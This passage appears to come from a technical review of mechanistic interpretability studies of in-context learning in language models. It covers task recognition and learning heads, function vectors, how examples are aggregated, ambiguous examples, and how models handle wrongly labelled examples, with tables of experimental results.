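| Mistral-7B | 9 | 99.33 | 19.23 |
| Llama3-8B | 18 | 97.33 | 50.49 |
| Llama3-70B | 80 | 99.33 | 41.23 |
| Qwen2-72B | 50 | 97.73 | 64.35 |

In Llama3-8B, the swap left the model at chance. The heads clearly mattered there, but the result doesn't show that their attention alone decided between the labels. All four tests used the same film reviews.

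### Moving towards the labels and choosing between them

In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for separate groups of attention heads behind task recognition and task learning, which Pan and colleagues had distinguished by changing labels. Their method uses the vector that a model has for each word it can produce. A word's logit is, apart from some rescaling, the dot product of its vector with the model's final state. The vectors for two labels span a plane. Moving the state towards this plane can make the label words as a group more likely, while turning it within the plane favours one label over the other.

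Let a be a head's output, P the projection onto the plane, and u₊ and u₋ the vectors for the correct and the wrong label. The two scores are

recognition score = ‖Pa‖

learning score = a·(u₊ − u₋) / ‖Pa‖.

The first score is the length of the part of the output that lies in the plane. The second measures how far that part points from the wrong label towards the correct one. With more than two labels, the plane becomes a larger subspace, and the second score averages over the wrong labels.

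Suppose, for illustration, that u₊ = (1, 0, 0) and u₋ = (0, 1, 0).

| Head output | Recognition score | Learning score | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 1) | 2.83 | 0 | Raises both equally |
| (0.3, −0.3, 2) | 0.42 | 1.41 | Raises the correct one and lowers the wrong one, by a little |
| (−2, −2, 1) | 2.83 | 0 | Lowers both equally |

The last row shows a weakness of the recognition score, which is equally high for a head that pushes the model away from both labels. The learning score divides by the length of the projection, so a head with a tiny effect can score as high as one with a large effect. The scores therefore only identify candidate heads, and ablation is needed to determine what those heads do.

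Yang, Cho and Inoue removed the top 3% of heads on each score, about 30 of the 1,024 in Llama3-8B. They measured accuracy and how often the answer was one of the labels in the prompt, right or wrong. Each prompt had eight examples, and the results are averages over seven classification datasets. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy fell with it. Without the learning heads, the model still answered with a label but more often chose the wrong one. Accuracy fell by about 30%, while the share of answers that were labels fell by only about 10%.

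They repeated the removals after changing the examples in two ways.

| Examples | Removing recognition heads | Removing learning heads |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Accuracy collapses because most answers are no longer labels | Accuracy falls, but most answers are still labels |
| Texts with their letters scrambled | Still does great damage | Has almost no effect |
| Labels replaced with arbitrary symbols such as 0 and 1 | Has little effect | Does about as much damage as with normal examples |

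The scrambled texts no longer show how inputs match labels, so the learning heads can contribute little. The same result would appear if scrambling had already brought accuracy close to chance.

The test with new labels is more informative because the researchers had selected the heads using the original labels. When the labels were changed to 0 and 1, heads that push the state towards "positive" and "negative" mattered little, but heads that distinguish "positive" from "negative" still mattered. The latter seem to contribute a judgement that the model can express with other labels, as Tao and colleagues' hypothesis requires.

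"Recognition" is therefore a broad name for the first group of heads, which seem to support a particular family of words rather than the task in general. That family can extend beyond the exact labels. When the researchers changed "positive" and "negative" to "favourable" and "unfavourable", removing the recognition heads still hurt performance considerably in most models. In five of six models, it hurt performance more than removing heads chosen by a simpler measure, how much they raised the original labels' logits.

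At least on film reviews, the recognition heads were in deeper layers than the learning heads. The recognition heads attended more to the examples' labels, while the learning heads attended mainly to the query. So the model seems to favour one answer before it fully narrows its output to the label words, which again fits the proposed order.

Yang, Cho and Inoue also added each group's outputs to prompts without examples. On classification, the outputs of the recognition heads restored accuracy to about the level reached with examples, while those of the learning heads helped less. The learning heads' outputs helped more when the task was to write a positive or negative film review, which has no fixed set of labels. A vector's success in a classification test may therefore come largely from the label words it supplies.

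Many of the recognition heads were also induction heads, and removing induction heads did similar damage. This seems to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's finding that induction heads matter little in larger models. But Yin and Steinhardt did not remove induction heads that also scored high as function-vector heads, whereas Yang, Cho and Inoue removed the heads that attended most from the final position to the examples' labels, without that exception.

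### Do examples remove information about other tasks?

Copying a label from an example can't explain how a model produces a correct label that no example contains. In *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho, Kato and colleagues (2025) described few-shot classification as a kind of copying. In their account, the model encodes each text, combines it with its label, and then retrieves the labels of texts similar to the query. They noted that this account might fail when the correct label is missing from the prompt.

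In their own ablation, they stopped the final position of Llama 3 8B from attending to the examples' labels in any layer. Accuracy fell from 68.6% to 58.3%, still above the 50.7% that the model achieved without examples. This suggests that the examples also help the model in some way that doesn't require the final position to attend to their labels directly.

*Mechanism of Task-Oriented Information Removal in In-Context Learning* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that examples also work by removing information. The paper proposes that the model's state at the end of the query contains information for many possible tasks, and that examples filter out what the intended task doesn't need. Without examples, a model given "Donald Trump, label:" might answer "President" when the designer wanted "Male".

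They first built such a filter by hand. If h is the state at the final position, the filter replaces it with

h′ = hEF,

where E compresses the state into a few numbers and F expands them back to full size. They trained E and F on film reviews without examples, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In Llama 3.2-1B, whose states have 2,048 numbers, compressing the state to just two raised accuracy substantially from a level near zero.

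Cho and colleagues then took a filter trained on the labels "positive" and "negative" and retrained one of its halves, E or F, for the labels "A" and "B". Retraining only F gave 84% accuracy, close to the 88% from retraining both halves, while retraining only E gave 0%. They conclude that E extracts the sentiment and F puts it into words, and they link this to Tao and colleagues' two functions.

The 84% shows that the compressed numbers contain sentiment in a form that can serve either set of labels. The 0% is less informative, because a fixed F can produce only the few directions it learned for "positive" and "negative". The result also shows that the filter can take sentiment from one direction in the state and write it into another that leads to "A" or "B", so the high accuracy doesn't show that removing information would be enough on its own.

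Cho and colleagues then tested whether ordinary examples have a similar effect by measuring how much of the variation between states fell within the directions kept by the filter. In the middle and late layers, this share grew with the number of examples and closely followed accuracy. Written instructions also raised accuracy, but they barely changed the share. A model can therefore do the task better without this kind of removal, although the removal may still be part of how examples help.

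For a causal test, they looked for heads whose removal lowered the share. They called these "denoising heads" and set the outputs of all of them to zero. They then compared the result with that of removing the same number of random heads from each layer. The table gives percentage accuracies with eight examples.

| Model | Examples | Intact | Without denoising heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
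| Llama 3.2-1B | Chosen at random | 71.02 | 55.04 | 67.29 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | Correct label absent | 14.54 | 1.06 | 10.65 |
| Llama 3-8B | Chosen at random | 77.63 | 72.05 | 76.38 |
| Llama 3-8B | Correct label absent | 21.66 | 7.52 | 18.94 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Chosen at random | 73.97 | 68.41 | 74.31 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Correct label absent | 23.49 | 11.59 | 26.82 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Chosen at random | 77.24 | 75.57 | 77.28 |
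| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Correct label absent | 48.70 | 37.51 | 46.32 |

Removing the denoising heads had the largest effect, relative to the starting accuracy, when the correct label was absent. With random examples, removing them had no statistically significant effect in the instruction-tuned Qwen model. The denoising heads were rarely induction heads, and the one whose attention the researchers illustrate attended mainly to the query. The researchers searched only some layers for these heads in the models larger than Llama 3.2-1B, so the figures may understate the heads' importance.

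The accuracy figures for absent labels also do not show what the model lost. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it was the model's top choice among all words. Suppose every example is labeled "negative" and the query is a good review. After the removal, accuracy would be zero if the model no longer represented the review as good, but also if it still did and answered "negative" because that is the only label it has seen.

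The account doesn't seem to cover every task. A trained filter helped the model name people's professions, but no filter improved on the unfiltered model for naming capitals. Cho and colleagues argue that the model can discard what distinguishes people who share a profession, but can't do the same for countries because each has its own capital. Task vectors work well for capitals, so removing information can't be the only way examples convey a task.

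### Task schema and binding

*Task Schema and Binding* (Kim, 2025) makes a similar distinction for tasks with many possible answers. The schema is the type of task, such as matching names to sports, and the binding is a particular link, such as "Tim → basketball". Kim tested nine models with 370 million to 13 billion parameters.

To transfer the schema, Kim replaced the output of a late MLP in a prompt that matched names to sports with the output from one that matched names to foods. The total probability of 50 food words rose in every trial. To transfer a binding, Kim copied the whole residual stream at a late layer from a prompt that linked Tim to basketball into one that linked Tim to tennis. The model then answered "basketball" 62% of the time. Kim interprets these results as a double dissociation, meaning that the schema and the binding can each change without the other.

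A double dissociation would require one patch that changes the type of answer but not the link, and another that does the opposite. The two percentages don't establish this. Any rise in the probability of food words counted as a success for the schema, but success for the binding required a change in the model's top answer. The second patch could also carry the schema as well as the binding, because the whole residual stream includes what the MLPs have written.

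The binding test also queried the same name in both prompts, so the patch may have copied the answer "basketball", much as late patches copied the donor's own word in Tao and colleagues' experiment.

The evidence for the schema is broader. In eight models, Kim replaced late MLP outputs in the sports task with outputs from another prompt of the same type. This preserved 89% to 149% of the examples' effect, while outputs from a different type of task preserved at most 9%. But raising the probability of food words is close to what the recognition heads do for labels. This increase shows that the model has identified the kind of word to produce, which is only part of identifying the task. By this measure, "name the person's favourite food" and "name the food the person hates" would have the same schema.

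Kim also classified the 11 failures in a smaller test of bindings. In eight, the model gave the output of another example, which Kim calls recency bias. But the definition counts the output of any wrong example, recent or not, so these eight cases don't show that the model preferred recent examples.

### Where the studies agree

All five studies separate, in some form, the choice of an answer from the words available to express it. Four also give evidence that the answer starts to form before the model settles on its label. Cho, Kato and colleagues found a further sign of this in Llama 3 70B. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal state at layer 34 of 80 was right 84% of the time, compared with 66% for the model's final answers. But the classifier was trained on 256 labelled cases, and its success doesn't show that the model uses the same information.

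The studies differ in how many models and tasks support their main causal results.

| Study | Models in the main causal tests | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | Four, with 7 to 70 billion parameters | Five classification datasets for changed labels, one for changed tasks |
| Yang, Cho and Inoue | Six, with 3 to 34 billion parameters | Seven classification datasets and some free writing |
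| Cho and colleagues | Five, with 1 to 13 billion parameters | Six classification datasets, but only one for the largest model |
| Sun and colleagues | Mainly Mistral-7B, with checks on three others | Mainly one set of film reviews |
| Kim | Eight for the schema, apparently one for the binding | Mainly matching names to sports |

Kim doesn't name the model behind the comparison of 100% with 62%, but the layer numbers fit OPT-1.3B, one of the smaller models tested. The studies of recognition heads and denoising heads share three authors, so their agreement is less independent than it looks.

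The studies differ on which attention heads select the correct label word. Sun and colleagues argue that heads that attend to the examples' labels do this, and report that swapping these heads' attention reversed most of Mistral-7B's answers. Yang, Cho and Inoue argue that these heads mainly supply the set of possible words, while heads that attend to the query favour the correct one.

The labels may explain the difference. A model that has classified a review as bad can produce the word "negative" without using the examples, but it needs them to learn that bad reviews are labelled 3. Sun and colleagues used arbitrary labels, while Yang, Cho and Inoue selected their heads using meaningful ones. Swapping the same heads' attention in one model, first with "positive" and "negative" as labels and then with digits, would test this explanation. If it is right, the swap should reverse the answers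 only when the labels are digits.

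## How does the model combine examples when some of them fit several tasks?

A past-tense prompt can mix ambiguous examples such as "put → put", which also fit copying, with unambiguous ones such as "go → went". The model then does the intended task only if the unambiguous examples outweigh the ambiguous ones. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) traces how Gemma-2 2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, combines information from separate examples, and describes two steps. The first, contextualisation, happens in the lower layers, where attention adds information from earlier examples to the representation of each later one. The second, aggregation, happens in the middle and upper layers, where the final position gathers information from all the examples.

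### Cutting the links between examples

Bakalova and colleagues treated a prompt as a network of positions linked by attention and looked for the smallest set of links that kept the model accurate. To cut the link from position A to position B, they replaced the keys and values B attends to at A with those from a prompt of random words in the same layout. A's keys and values stayed the same for all other positions. They made each cut in all layers and attention heads at once.

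They began with a network that processes each example separately. It keeps only the links from each input to its own output, from each output to the final position, and from the query to the final position. They then added links between examples where needed. The table gives percentage accuracies with ten examples.

| Task | Full model | Examples processed separately | With selected links between examples |
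|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the word | 100 | 96 | None needed |
| Present to past tense | 99 | 93 | 94 |
| Person to sport | 91 | 80 | 87 |
| Country to capital | 88 | 41 | 80 |
| Capitalise the word | 99 | 55 | 97 |

Processing each example separately was almost enough for copying and past tenses, but not for capital cities or capitalisation. The researchers chose the extra links using the 2B model. With ten examples, the same links also recovered at least 90% of full accuracy in the 9B and 27B versions, where separate processing gave only 16% and 34% on capitalisation.

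To test what the links carry, the researchers replaced the information passing through them with information from other prompts. The model stayed accurate when the final position received outputs from different but valid examples of the same task, so these links carry information about the task rather than about particular words. When the final position received outputs from mismatched pairs such as "France → London", the model failed on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, matching people to sports, it kept over 90% of its accuracy. For that task, the examples only had to pair a person with a sport, even if it was the wrong one, which may help explain why random labels lowered accuracy so little on some of Min and colleagues' datasets.

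The links between examples mostly carried the type of word involved, such as "countries" or "cities", and only sometimes the rule itself. Without this information, the model often copied the query or another word from the prompt.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) also suggests that task information comes mainly from the outputs. Its paired prompts contain the same examples and differ only in which label goes with which class. This labeling rule's direct contribution to the answer came mainly from the label positions.

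### When most examples are ambiguous

Bakalova and colleagues then replaced some of the past-tense examples with verbs that don't change in the past tense, such as "put" and "spread". The table gives percentage accuracies on the same task when the queries are verbs that do change.

| Ambiguous examples | Full model | Examples processed separately | Neighbouring examples linked |
|---|---|---|---|
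| 0 of 10 | 99 | 93 | 94 |
| 3 of 10 | 98 | 95 | 98 |
| 5 of 10 | 98 | 80 | 93 |
| 7 of 10 | 95 | 56 | 68 |
| 1 of 3 | 98 | 66 | 73 |
| 2 of 3 | 66 | 34 | 41 |

When seven of the ten examples were ambiguous, the full model still did the intended task, but processing the examples separately cut its accuracy to 56%. In most of the errors, the model copied the query. Adding more links, including some that run through the separators between words, brought accuracy back to 90%. Each test used about 100 queries, so a score of 56% has a margin of error of roughly 10 points.

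The full model also combines examples imperfectly. When a prompt contained two ambiguous examples and one unambiguous example that ruled out copying, its accuracy was only 66%.

Contextualisation could help in two ways. Reading "go → went" might change how the model represents the ambiguous example "put → put", so that it signals the past tense. The model might instead represent "go → went" differently after reading "put → put", which would give "go → went" more influence. To test this, the researchers took activations from prompts whose examples were all ambiguous or all unambiguous, and swapped them in for what the final position reads from one kind of example.

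| Replaced information | Donor prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 90% |
| From the ambiguous examples | All ambiguous | 90% |
| From the ambiguous examples | All unambiguous | 94% |
| From the unambiguous examples | All ambiguous | 2% |
| From the unambiguous examples | All unambiguous | 46% |

The second row is evidence against the idea that the model has to reinterpret "put → put", because activations from a prompt with no unambiguous examples worked just as well at those positions. The 2% in the fourth row shows that the ambiguous examples couldn't convey the past tense on their own, even after the model had read them alongside unambiguous ones.

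The last row is more surprising because accuracy fell by almost half even though the replacements came from correct, unambiguous past-tense examples. Those examples were in a prompt with no ambiguous ones, and Bakalova and colleagues conclude that an unambiguous example needs to be processed together with the ambiguous ones before it can override them. Because they replaced keys and values together, the experiment can't show whether this processing makes the example attract more attention or changes the information it provides.

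### A prompt's function vector as a weighted sum

Wang and colleagues separated these two possibilities in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*. They tested six Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters on five ordinary tasks and five tasks that mixed ambiguous and unambiguous examples. They extracted a function vector from each prompt, whereas Todd and colleagues had averaged over many prompts.

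They first asked how much each example contributes. They let the final position attend to only one example and the query, and called the resulting function vector vᵢ. They then approximated the whole prompt's function vector as a weighted sum:

v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ.

Each weight depends on an example's place in the prompt and is the same for every prompt in a batch. In Gemma-2 2B, the main model, the average cosine similarity between the sum and the real vector was at least 0.925. Adding the sum to a bare query also recovered most of the real vector's effect on accuracy.

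This match was not guaranteed, even though function vectors come from attention, which computes weighted sums. The attention weights depend on the whole prompt, so removing the other examples could have changed them unpredictably. Wang and colleagues also paired each prompt with vectors from the examples of other prompts, and the cosine similarity was still about 0.80 to 0.85. Much of the match therefore comes from what all prompts for a task have in common, and using the right examples improves the match less than 0.925 alone would suggest.

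The sum became less accurate in a small check with 20 examples. Across two tasks and two Gemma models, the reconstructed vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.97 with the real vectors and reached 82% to 112% of their accuracy.

A simplified calculation shows how the weights can favor one task over another. Suppose a vector has two numbers, one for the past tense and one for copying. An unambiguous example contributes (1, 0), and an ambiguous one (0, 1). These vectors are invented, but the weights come from Wang and colleagues' five-example past-tense prompts in Gemma-2 2B. "Isolated" means that the examples couldn't attend to each other.

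| Example | Vector | Weight, examples isolated | Weight, examples linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| put → put | (0, 1) | 0.099 | 0.209 |
| go → went | (1, 0) | 0.209 | 0.395 |
| let → let | (0, 1) | 0.164 | 0.066 |
| make → made | (1, 0) | 0.315 | 0.497 |
| set → set | (0, 1) | 0.350 | −0.011 |
| Weighted sum | | (0.52, 0.61) | (0.89, 0.26) |

Copying narrowly beats the past tense when the examples are isolated, but the past tense wins easily when they can attend to each other, even though the five vectors haven't changed.

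Part of this shift probably comes from the position of the examples, not their ambiguity. The unambiguous examples were always second and fourth, and their share of the total weight rose from 46% to 77%. But the share of the second and fourth examples also rose in ordinary past-tense prompts, from 36% to 49%, although no example in those prompts is ambiguous. The individual weights are also hard to estimate precisely, because the example vectors are similar and a higher weight on one can make up for a lower weight on another.

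### Why unambiguous examples attract attention

Attention gives a more direct measure. In past-tense prompts with ten examples, three of them unambiguous, the function-vector heads gave those three 32% of their attention when the examples could not attend to each other, close to the 30% expected from an even spread. When the examples could attend to each other, the share rose to 61%, so each unambiguous example received, on average, over three times as much attention as each ambiguous one.

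In other prompts, the heads clearly favoured unambiguous examples even when the examples were isolated. To test whether this preference came from the examples' keys, Wang and colleagues kept the query vector at the final position fixed and gave the ambiguous examples keys from unambiguous examples in other prompts. The preference disappeared, leaving mostly an effect of position. Giving the unambiguous examples keys from ambiguous ones had a similar result. An example's own key can therefore lead the heads to favour it, even if the model hasn't compared it with the other examples.

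The heads may respond to something simpler than how informative an example is. In four of the five ambiguous tasks, the ambiguous examples leave the input unchanged:

| Intended task | Ambiguous example | Unambiguous example |
|---|---|---|
| Present to past tense | let → let | make → made |
| Simplified to traditional Chinese | 堂 → 堂 | 卫 → 衛 |
| English to French | menu → menu | soldier → soldat |
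| Capitalise the word | Jupiter → Jupiter | indigo → Indigo |
| English to Japanese | university → 大学 (also correct Chinese) | onion → 玉ねぎ |

A head that gave more attention to any example whose output differed from its input would appear to select informative examples in the first four tasks. It would not give some examples more attention than others in the Japanese task, where every output differs from its input. Wang and colleagues' figures are consistent with this explanation. They scored how evenly the heads spread their attention, with 1 meaning perfectly evenly. With ten examples, linking them lowered the score from 0.983 to 0.881 in the past-tense task, but only from 0.992 to 0.976 in the Japanese task, the smallest drop of the five tasks.

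Testing the model with copying as the intended task would help to distinguish the explanations. "Go → go" would then be the unambiguous example and "put → put" the ambiguous one. A head that attends to changed words should not attend more to either example, since neither changes the word, while a head that attends to informative examples should attend more to "go → go".

### Where heads look and what they read

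The two-by-two test described earlier measures how much of the benefit of linking the examples comes from where the heads attend (the queries and keys) and how much comes from the information they retrieve there (the values). Wang and colleagues ran it on 180 combinations of model, ambiguous task, prompt length and example order. They counted a contribution if it raised the function vector's accuracy by at least 5 percentage points on average.

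| Model | Combinations | Where heads look contributes | What they read contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 30 | 25 | 13 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 30 | 28 | 22 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 30 | 19 | 9 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 30 | 23 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 30 | 24 | 1 |
| All | 180 | 146 | 56 |

When some examples fit several tasks, changes in which tokens the heads attend to helped in most combinations for every model. On ordinary tasks, these changes helped in only 37 of 90 combinations. Changes in the values the heads read helped often in Gemma-2 9B but rarely in Gemma-2 27B or Llama-3.1 8B. The table doesn't separate harmful changes from negligible ones, but Wang and colleagues report that changes to the values sometimes made the function vector worse.

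This difference explains an apparent conflict with the results of Bakalova and colleagues. On ordinary tasks, they replaced the key or query vectors with those from other valid prompts, and accuracy changed by no more than four points. It makes little difference which examples the model attends to if they all carry nearly the same task vector, but it starts to matter when some carry a rival task.

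Wang and colleagues also tested what shapes the query vector at the final position by recomputing it after replacing either the examples or the query that ends the prompt. Replacing the query mainly reduced the total attention to the examples. Replacing the examples moved attention from unambiguous examples to ambiguous ones, and on most ambiguous tasks it lowered the function vector's accuracy much more than replacing the query did. In these tasks, the examples largely determine which of them the heads attend to most.

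Capitalisation was the only task in which replacing the query caused both the larger disturbance to the preference for unambiguous examples and the larger loss of accuracy. This may be because a lower-case query such as "table" is more like the input "indigo" than like "Jupiter", which already helps the model identify the examples that show how to handle the query.

An exploratory experiment in Gemma-2 2B suggests that the query vector doesn't have to encode the intended rule. The researchers took query vectors from prompts whose examples copied the input, copied the output or reversed the mapping, then inserted them into the original prompts. Accuracy often stayed within a few points of the original. The heads may therefore find the right examples before the model identifies the task, and the model may identify it only from the information the heads retrieve from those examples.

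Wang and colleagues also studied a simplified transformer with one attention head and two possible tasks. They argue that its best solution gives less attention to ambiguous examples whenever a prompt also contains unambiguous ones. This makes the preference a plausible result of training but doesn't show how a large model recognises an unambiguous example.

### Do more examples strengthen an existing computation?

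If heads already respond to unambiguous examples, additional examples might strengthen an existing computation rather than create a new one. Wessel tested this with the rules ABA and ABB, where the third word repeats the first or the second, respectively. A single example such as "river ^ stone ^ river" already rules out ABB. But Gemma 2-2B followed ABA only 17% of the time with one example, compared with 93% with four and 99% with ten.

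Wessel copied the outputs of selected heads from three groups in a ten-example prompt into a one-example prompt that kept only the last example. Symbolic abstraction heads act at the third word of an example, while symbolic induction heads and retrieval heads act at the final position. Copying the outputs of all three groups raised accuracy on ABA from 17% to 88%. The table gives results for all three models, including a stricter test that copied only the induction heads' outputs from a prompt with entirely different words.

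| Model and rule | One example | All three groups copied | Induction heads, different words | Random heads copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B, ABA | 16.5 | 87.5 | 54.0 | 9.0 |
| Gemma 2-2B, ABB | 57.0 | 93.0 | 78.0 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, ABA | 59.5 | 94.5 | 83.0 | 66.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, ABB | 66.5 | 97.5 | 81.0 | 72.5 |
| Qwen 3-4B, ABA | 27.0 | 95.5 | 56.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen 3-4B, ABB | 55.0 | 97.0 | 68.5 | 59.5 |

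The 88% accuracy could partly reflect copying of the answer, since the retrieval heads alone raised accuracy to 67%. Wessel argues that copying the answer would have raised accuracy to 99%, matching the ten-example prompt. But copying a limited number of heads might transfer only part of the answer's signal, which would leave accuracy below 99%. The 54% in the stricter test is better evidence that the heads carry the rule.

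In Llama 3.1-8B, copying only the abstraction heads at the single example raised ABA accuracy from 59.5% to 82%. The model's own later heads then completed the task, so they could already use a stronger signal. In Gemma, the same change raised accuracy only from 16.5% to 19.5%.

The main heads also stayed largely the same as Wessel added examples. In Gemma, four induction heads ranked in the top five at every prompt length tested, from one to ten examples, while the effect of individual heads grew up to eightfold. The top heads changed more in Qwen, where only one induction head stayed in the top five throughout.

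Function vectors seem to use the same later heads. In Gemma, adding the ABA function vector to a prompt without examples raised accuracy from 1% to 86%. Disabling the induction heads lowered this to 65%, and disabling the retrieval heads lowered it to 13%. The vector could replace much of what the induction heads supply, but the model still needed the retrieval heads to turn the rule into a word.

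Wessel concludes that examples amplify a "latent circuit" in the model's weights. The weights don't change while a model reads a prompt, so every component it uses must exist beforehand. The more informative finding is that a model reading a prompt with one example can use signals copied from a prompt with ten, and that mostly the same heads carry them. The copied signals depended on the other nine examples, so this doesn't show that the model infers the rule from one. Repeating a word is also a familiar operation, so the result may not extend to less familiar mappings.

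Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, found a similar gradual change on another task, naming an object from its description. As the number of examples rose from 1 to 24, the relations among the model's representations of different objects became more consistent across different sets of examples, and Llama-3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 75% to 88%.

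### Several tasks at once

Examples can also strengthen more than one task at once. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* tested prompts that mixed examples of three or four tasks, with 20 examples of each in random order. In one set, some examples gave a country's capital, others its continent, and others its name in uppercase. In all four sets, GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B typically gave a noticeable probability to the correct answers for at least two tasks.

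The probabilities of the answers didn't simply match the mix of examples in the prompt. One prompt contained equal numbers of sums answered in digits, English, French and Spanish, but for the query "91 + 83", the four correct answers had probabilities of about 52%, 13%, 11% and 22%. Once a model has produced the first token, it usually continues with a single task, so the final text may show no sign of the others.

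The paper also describes a small model trained on prompts that each contained only one task, such as returning the second or the sixth character of a string. When a prompt later mixed these two tasks, the probability the model gave each task's answer roughly matched that task's share of the examples. With 12 examples of one task and 8 of the other, the model would give the first task's answer a probability of roughly 60%, whereas the Bayesian reader described earlier, who assumed a single task and a 5% chance of a wrong label, would favour the first task by 19⁴, or about 130,000 to 1.

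The mixture was also visible in the task vectors of Llama-3 8B. On a two-dimensional plot, vectors from prompts that mixed two tasks fell roughly on the line between the vectors for each task alone, at a point that depended on the proportions. The researchers had chosen the two axes to separate the tasks, so the plot could miss differences in other directions. They therefore ran a causal test, patching a blend of the two single-task vectors into a bare query:

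v = λv₁ + (1 − λ)v₂.

The model then gave some probability to both answers, and changing λ shifted the balance between them. But compared with a real mixed prompt, it gave more probability to unrelated answers, and the balance followed λ less closely. Blending vectors is therefore enough to make a model represent two tasks at once, but it doesn't fully reproduce the effect of mixed examples.

Examples of different tasks compete in these prompts, although the task is clear from most individual examples. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) similarly reports that probes could detect two rules at once when one of four examples followed a conflicting rule.

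### When no example separates the tasks

No published study appears to have taken activations from a prompt in which every example fits both tasks and inserted them into another prompt to test which task the model performs. Si and colleagues measured which feature a model follows in such cases, but by changing the prompt rather than the activations.

Two of the experiments above come close to testing this. Bakalova and colleagues replaced the information from unambiguous examples with activations from all-ambiguous prompts, and accuracy on the past tense fell to 2%. This suggests that the all-ambiguous prompts didn't convey the past tense, but it doesn't show that they conveyed copying. The recipient prompt also kept its own seven ambiguous examples, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the donor's task.

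Wang and colleagues compared average function vectors from all-ambiguous and all-unambiguous prompts. The cosine similarity between the vectors was typically well above 0.6 and often above 0.8. However, both vectors could share information such as "answer with an English verb" and still differ on whether to change the verb. The researchers didn't test which task the all-ambiguous vector would make the model perform.

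When a prompt mixes ambiguous and unambiguous examples, the model succeeds by giving more attention to the unambiguous ones. This doesn't show what the model does when every example fits several tasks. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, the model blends tasks because the prompt includes examples of each, which push it toward different answers. With only ambiguous examples, the model might also blend the tasks, or it might follow whichever task it already prefers.

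The patching test described earlier for a doubtful donor would address this question directly. The donor prompt could contain ten verbs that don't change in the past tense, so that every example fits both the past-tense task and copying. The reference vectors would come from examples like "make → made" for the past tense and "make → make" for copying. If patching then raised the probability of both "went" and "go" on a bare query such as "go", that would suggest the model blends the two tasks.

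If the model selects a task only when it processes the donor's query, the vector may depend on that query as well as on the examples. Repeating the test with donor queries such as "make", "put" and "table" would show whether the examples alone had determined the task.

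## What does the model do with wrongly labelled examples?

A model can ignore a wrong label, follow whatever pattern the wrong labels form, or lose track of the task. Either of the last two could lower accuracy. To tell them apart, researchers have looked inside models for signs that the ordinary answer forms first and a later component replaces it.

### Reading out an answer at every layer

The first detailed study of this kind, *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023), is now mainly of historical interest because its largest model had 20 billion parameters and dates from 2022. The study gave 11 models up to 40 examples from each of 14 text-classification datasets, on subjects such as sentiment, hate speech and paraphrase. It compared correct labels with permuted labels, random labels, and a half-and-half mix of correct and permuted labels. With 40 examples, GPT-J's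 accuracy was 28 points lower with permuted labels than with correct ones, 15 points lower with random labels, and 12 points lower with the mix.

On the nine datasets with more than two classes, the researchers could check whether GPT-J was following the permuted labels or making other errors. As the number of permuted examples rose to 40, the model became about twice as likely to choose the permuted label, so at least part of the drop in accuracy came from following the wrong labels.

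The researchers then used the "logit lens", which applies the model's own output step to the residual stream partway through the network:

logitsₗ = W · LayerNorm(hₗ).

Here hₗ is the stream at the last position after layer l, LayerNorm rescales it, and W turns it into a score for each possible next token. Unlike a probe, the lens needs no training. A high score for the answer means that the stream already represents it along directions that the output step uses. A low score is less informative, because an early layer may hold the answer in another form.

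A model can also lean towards one label whatever the input. To correct for this in two-class tasks, the researchers counted an answer as right if the correct label's probability was above that label's median probability across the dataset.

In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and permuted labels, but the two then diverged sharply. In GPT-J, this happened between layers 13 and 14 of 28 on all but two datasets. Accuracy tended to keep rising with correct labels but fell with permuted ones, and on all but one dataset the answer read out after layer 16 was more accurate than the model's final answer. Halawi and colleagues call this "overthinking".

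When the researchers tried 15 prompt formats on one set of film reviews with permuted labels, accuracy rose and then fell in only ten of them. Stopping early also improved accuracy on most datasets when the labels were correct, so wrong labels can't be the only reason the last layers reduce accuracy.

### Heads that copy labels from similar examples

To find out which late components lower accuracy, Halawi and colleagues set the outputs of all late attention heads to zero, then did the same for the late MLPs. The table gives average percentage accuracies, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

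| Model | Permuted labels, full model | Without late heads | Without late MLPs | Correct labels, full model | Without late heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (1.5B) | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 54.2 | 54.1 |
| GPT-J (6B) | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 65.5 | 64.5 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 61.7 | 60.9 |

In GPT-J, removing the late heads raised accuracy by ten points, while removing the late MLPs barely changed it. In GPT-NeoX, the largest model, removing the late heads didn't raise accuracy, and removing the late layers entirely raised it by less than a point. The evidence that late heads cause the errors is therefore strong for only one of these three models.

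The researchers next looked for individual heads in GPT-J that attend to the labels of examples in the same class as the query. They scored each head by

PM = A_same − A_other / (C − 1),

where A_same is the head's total attention to labels that follow inputs of the query's class, A_other is its attention to the remaining labels, and C is the number of classes. With three classes, a head that puts 0.6 of its attention on the first group and 0.2 on the second scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. A head that spreads its attention evenly over equally common classes scores zero.

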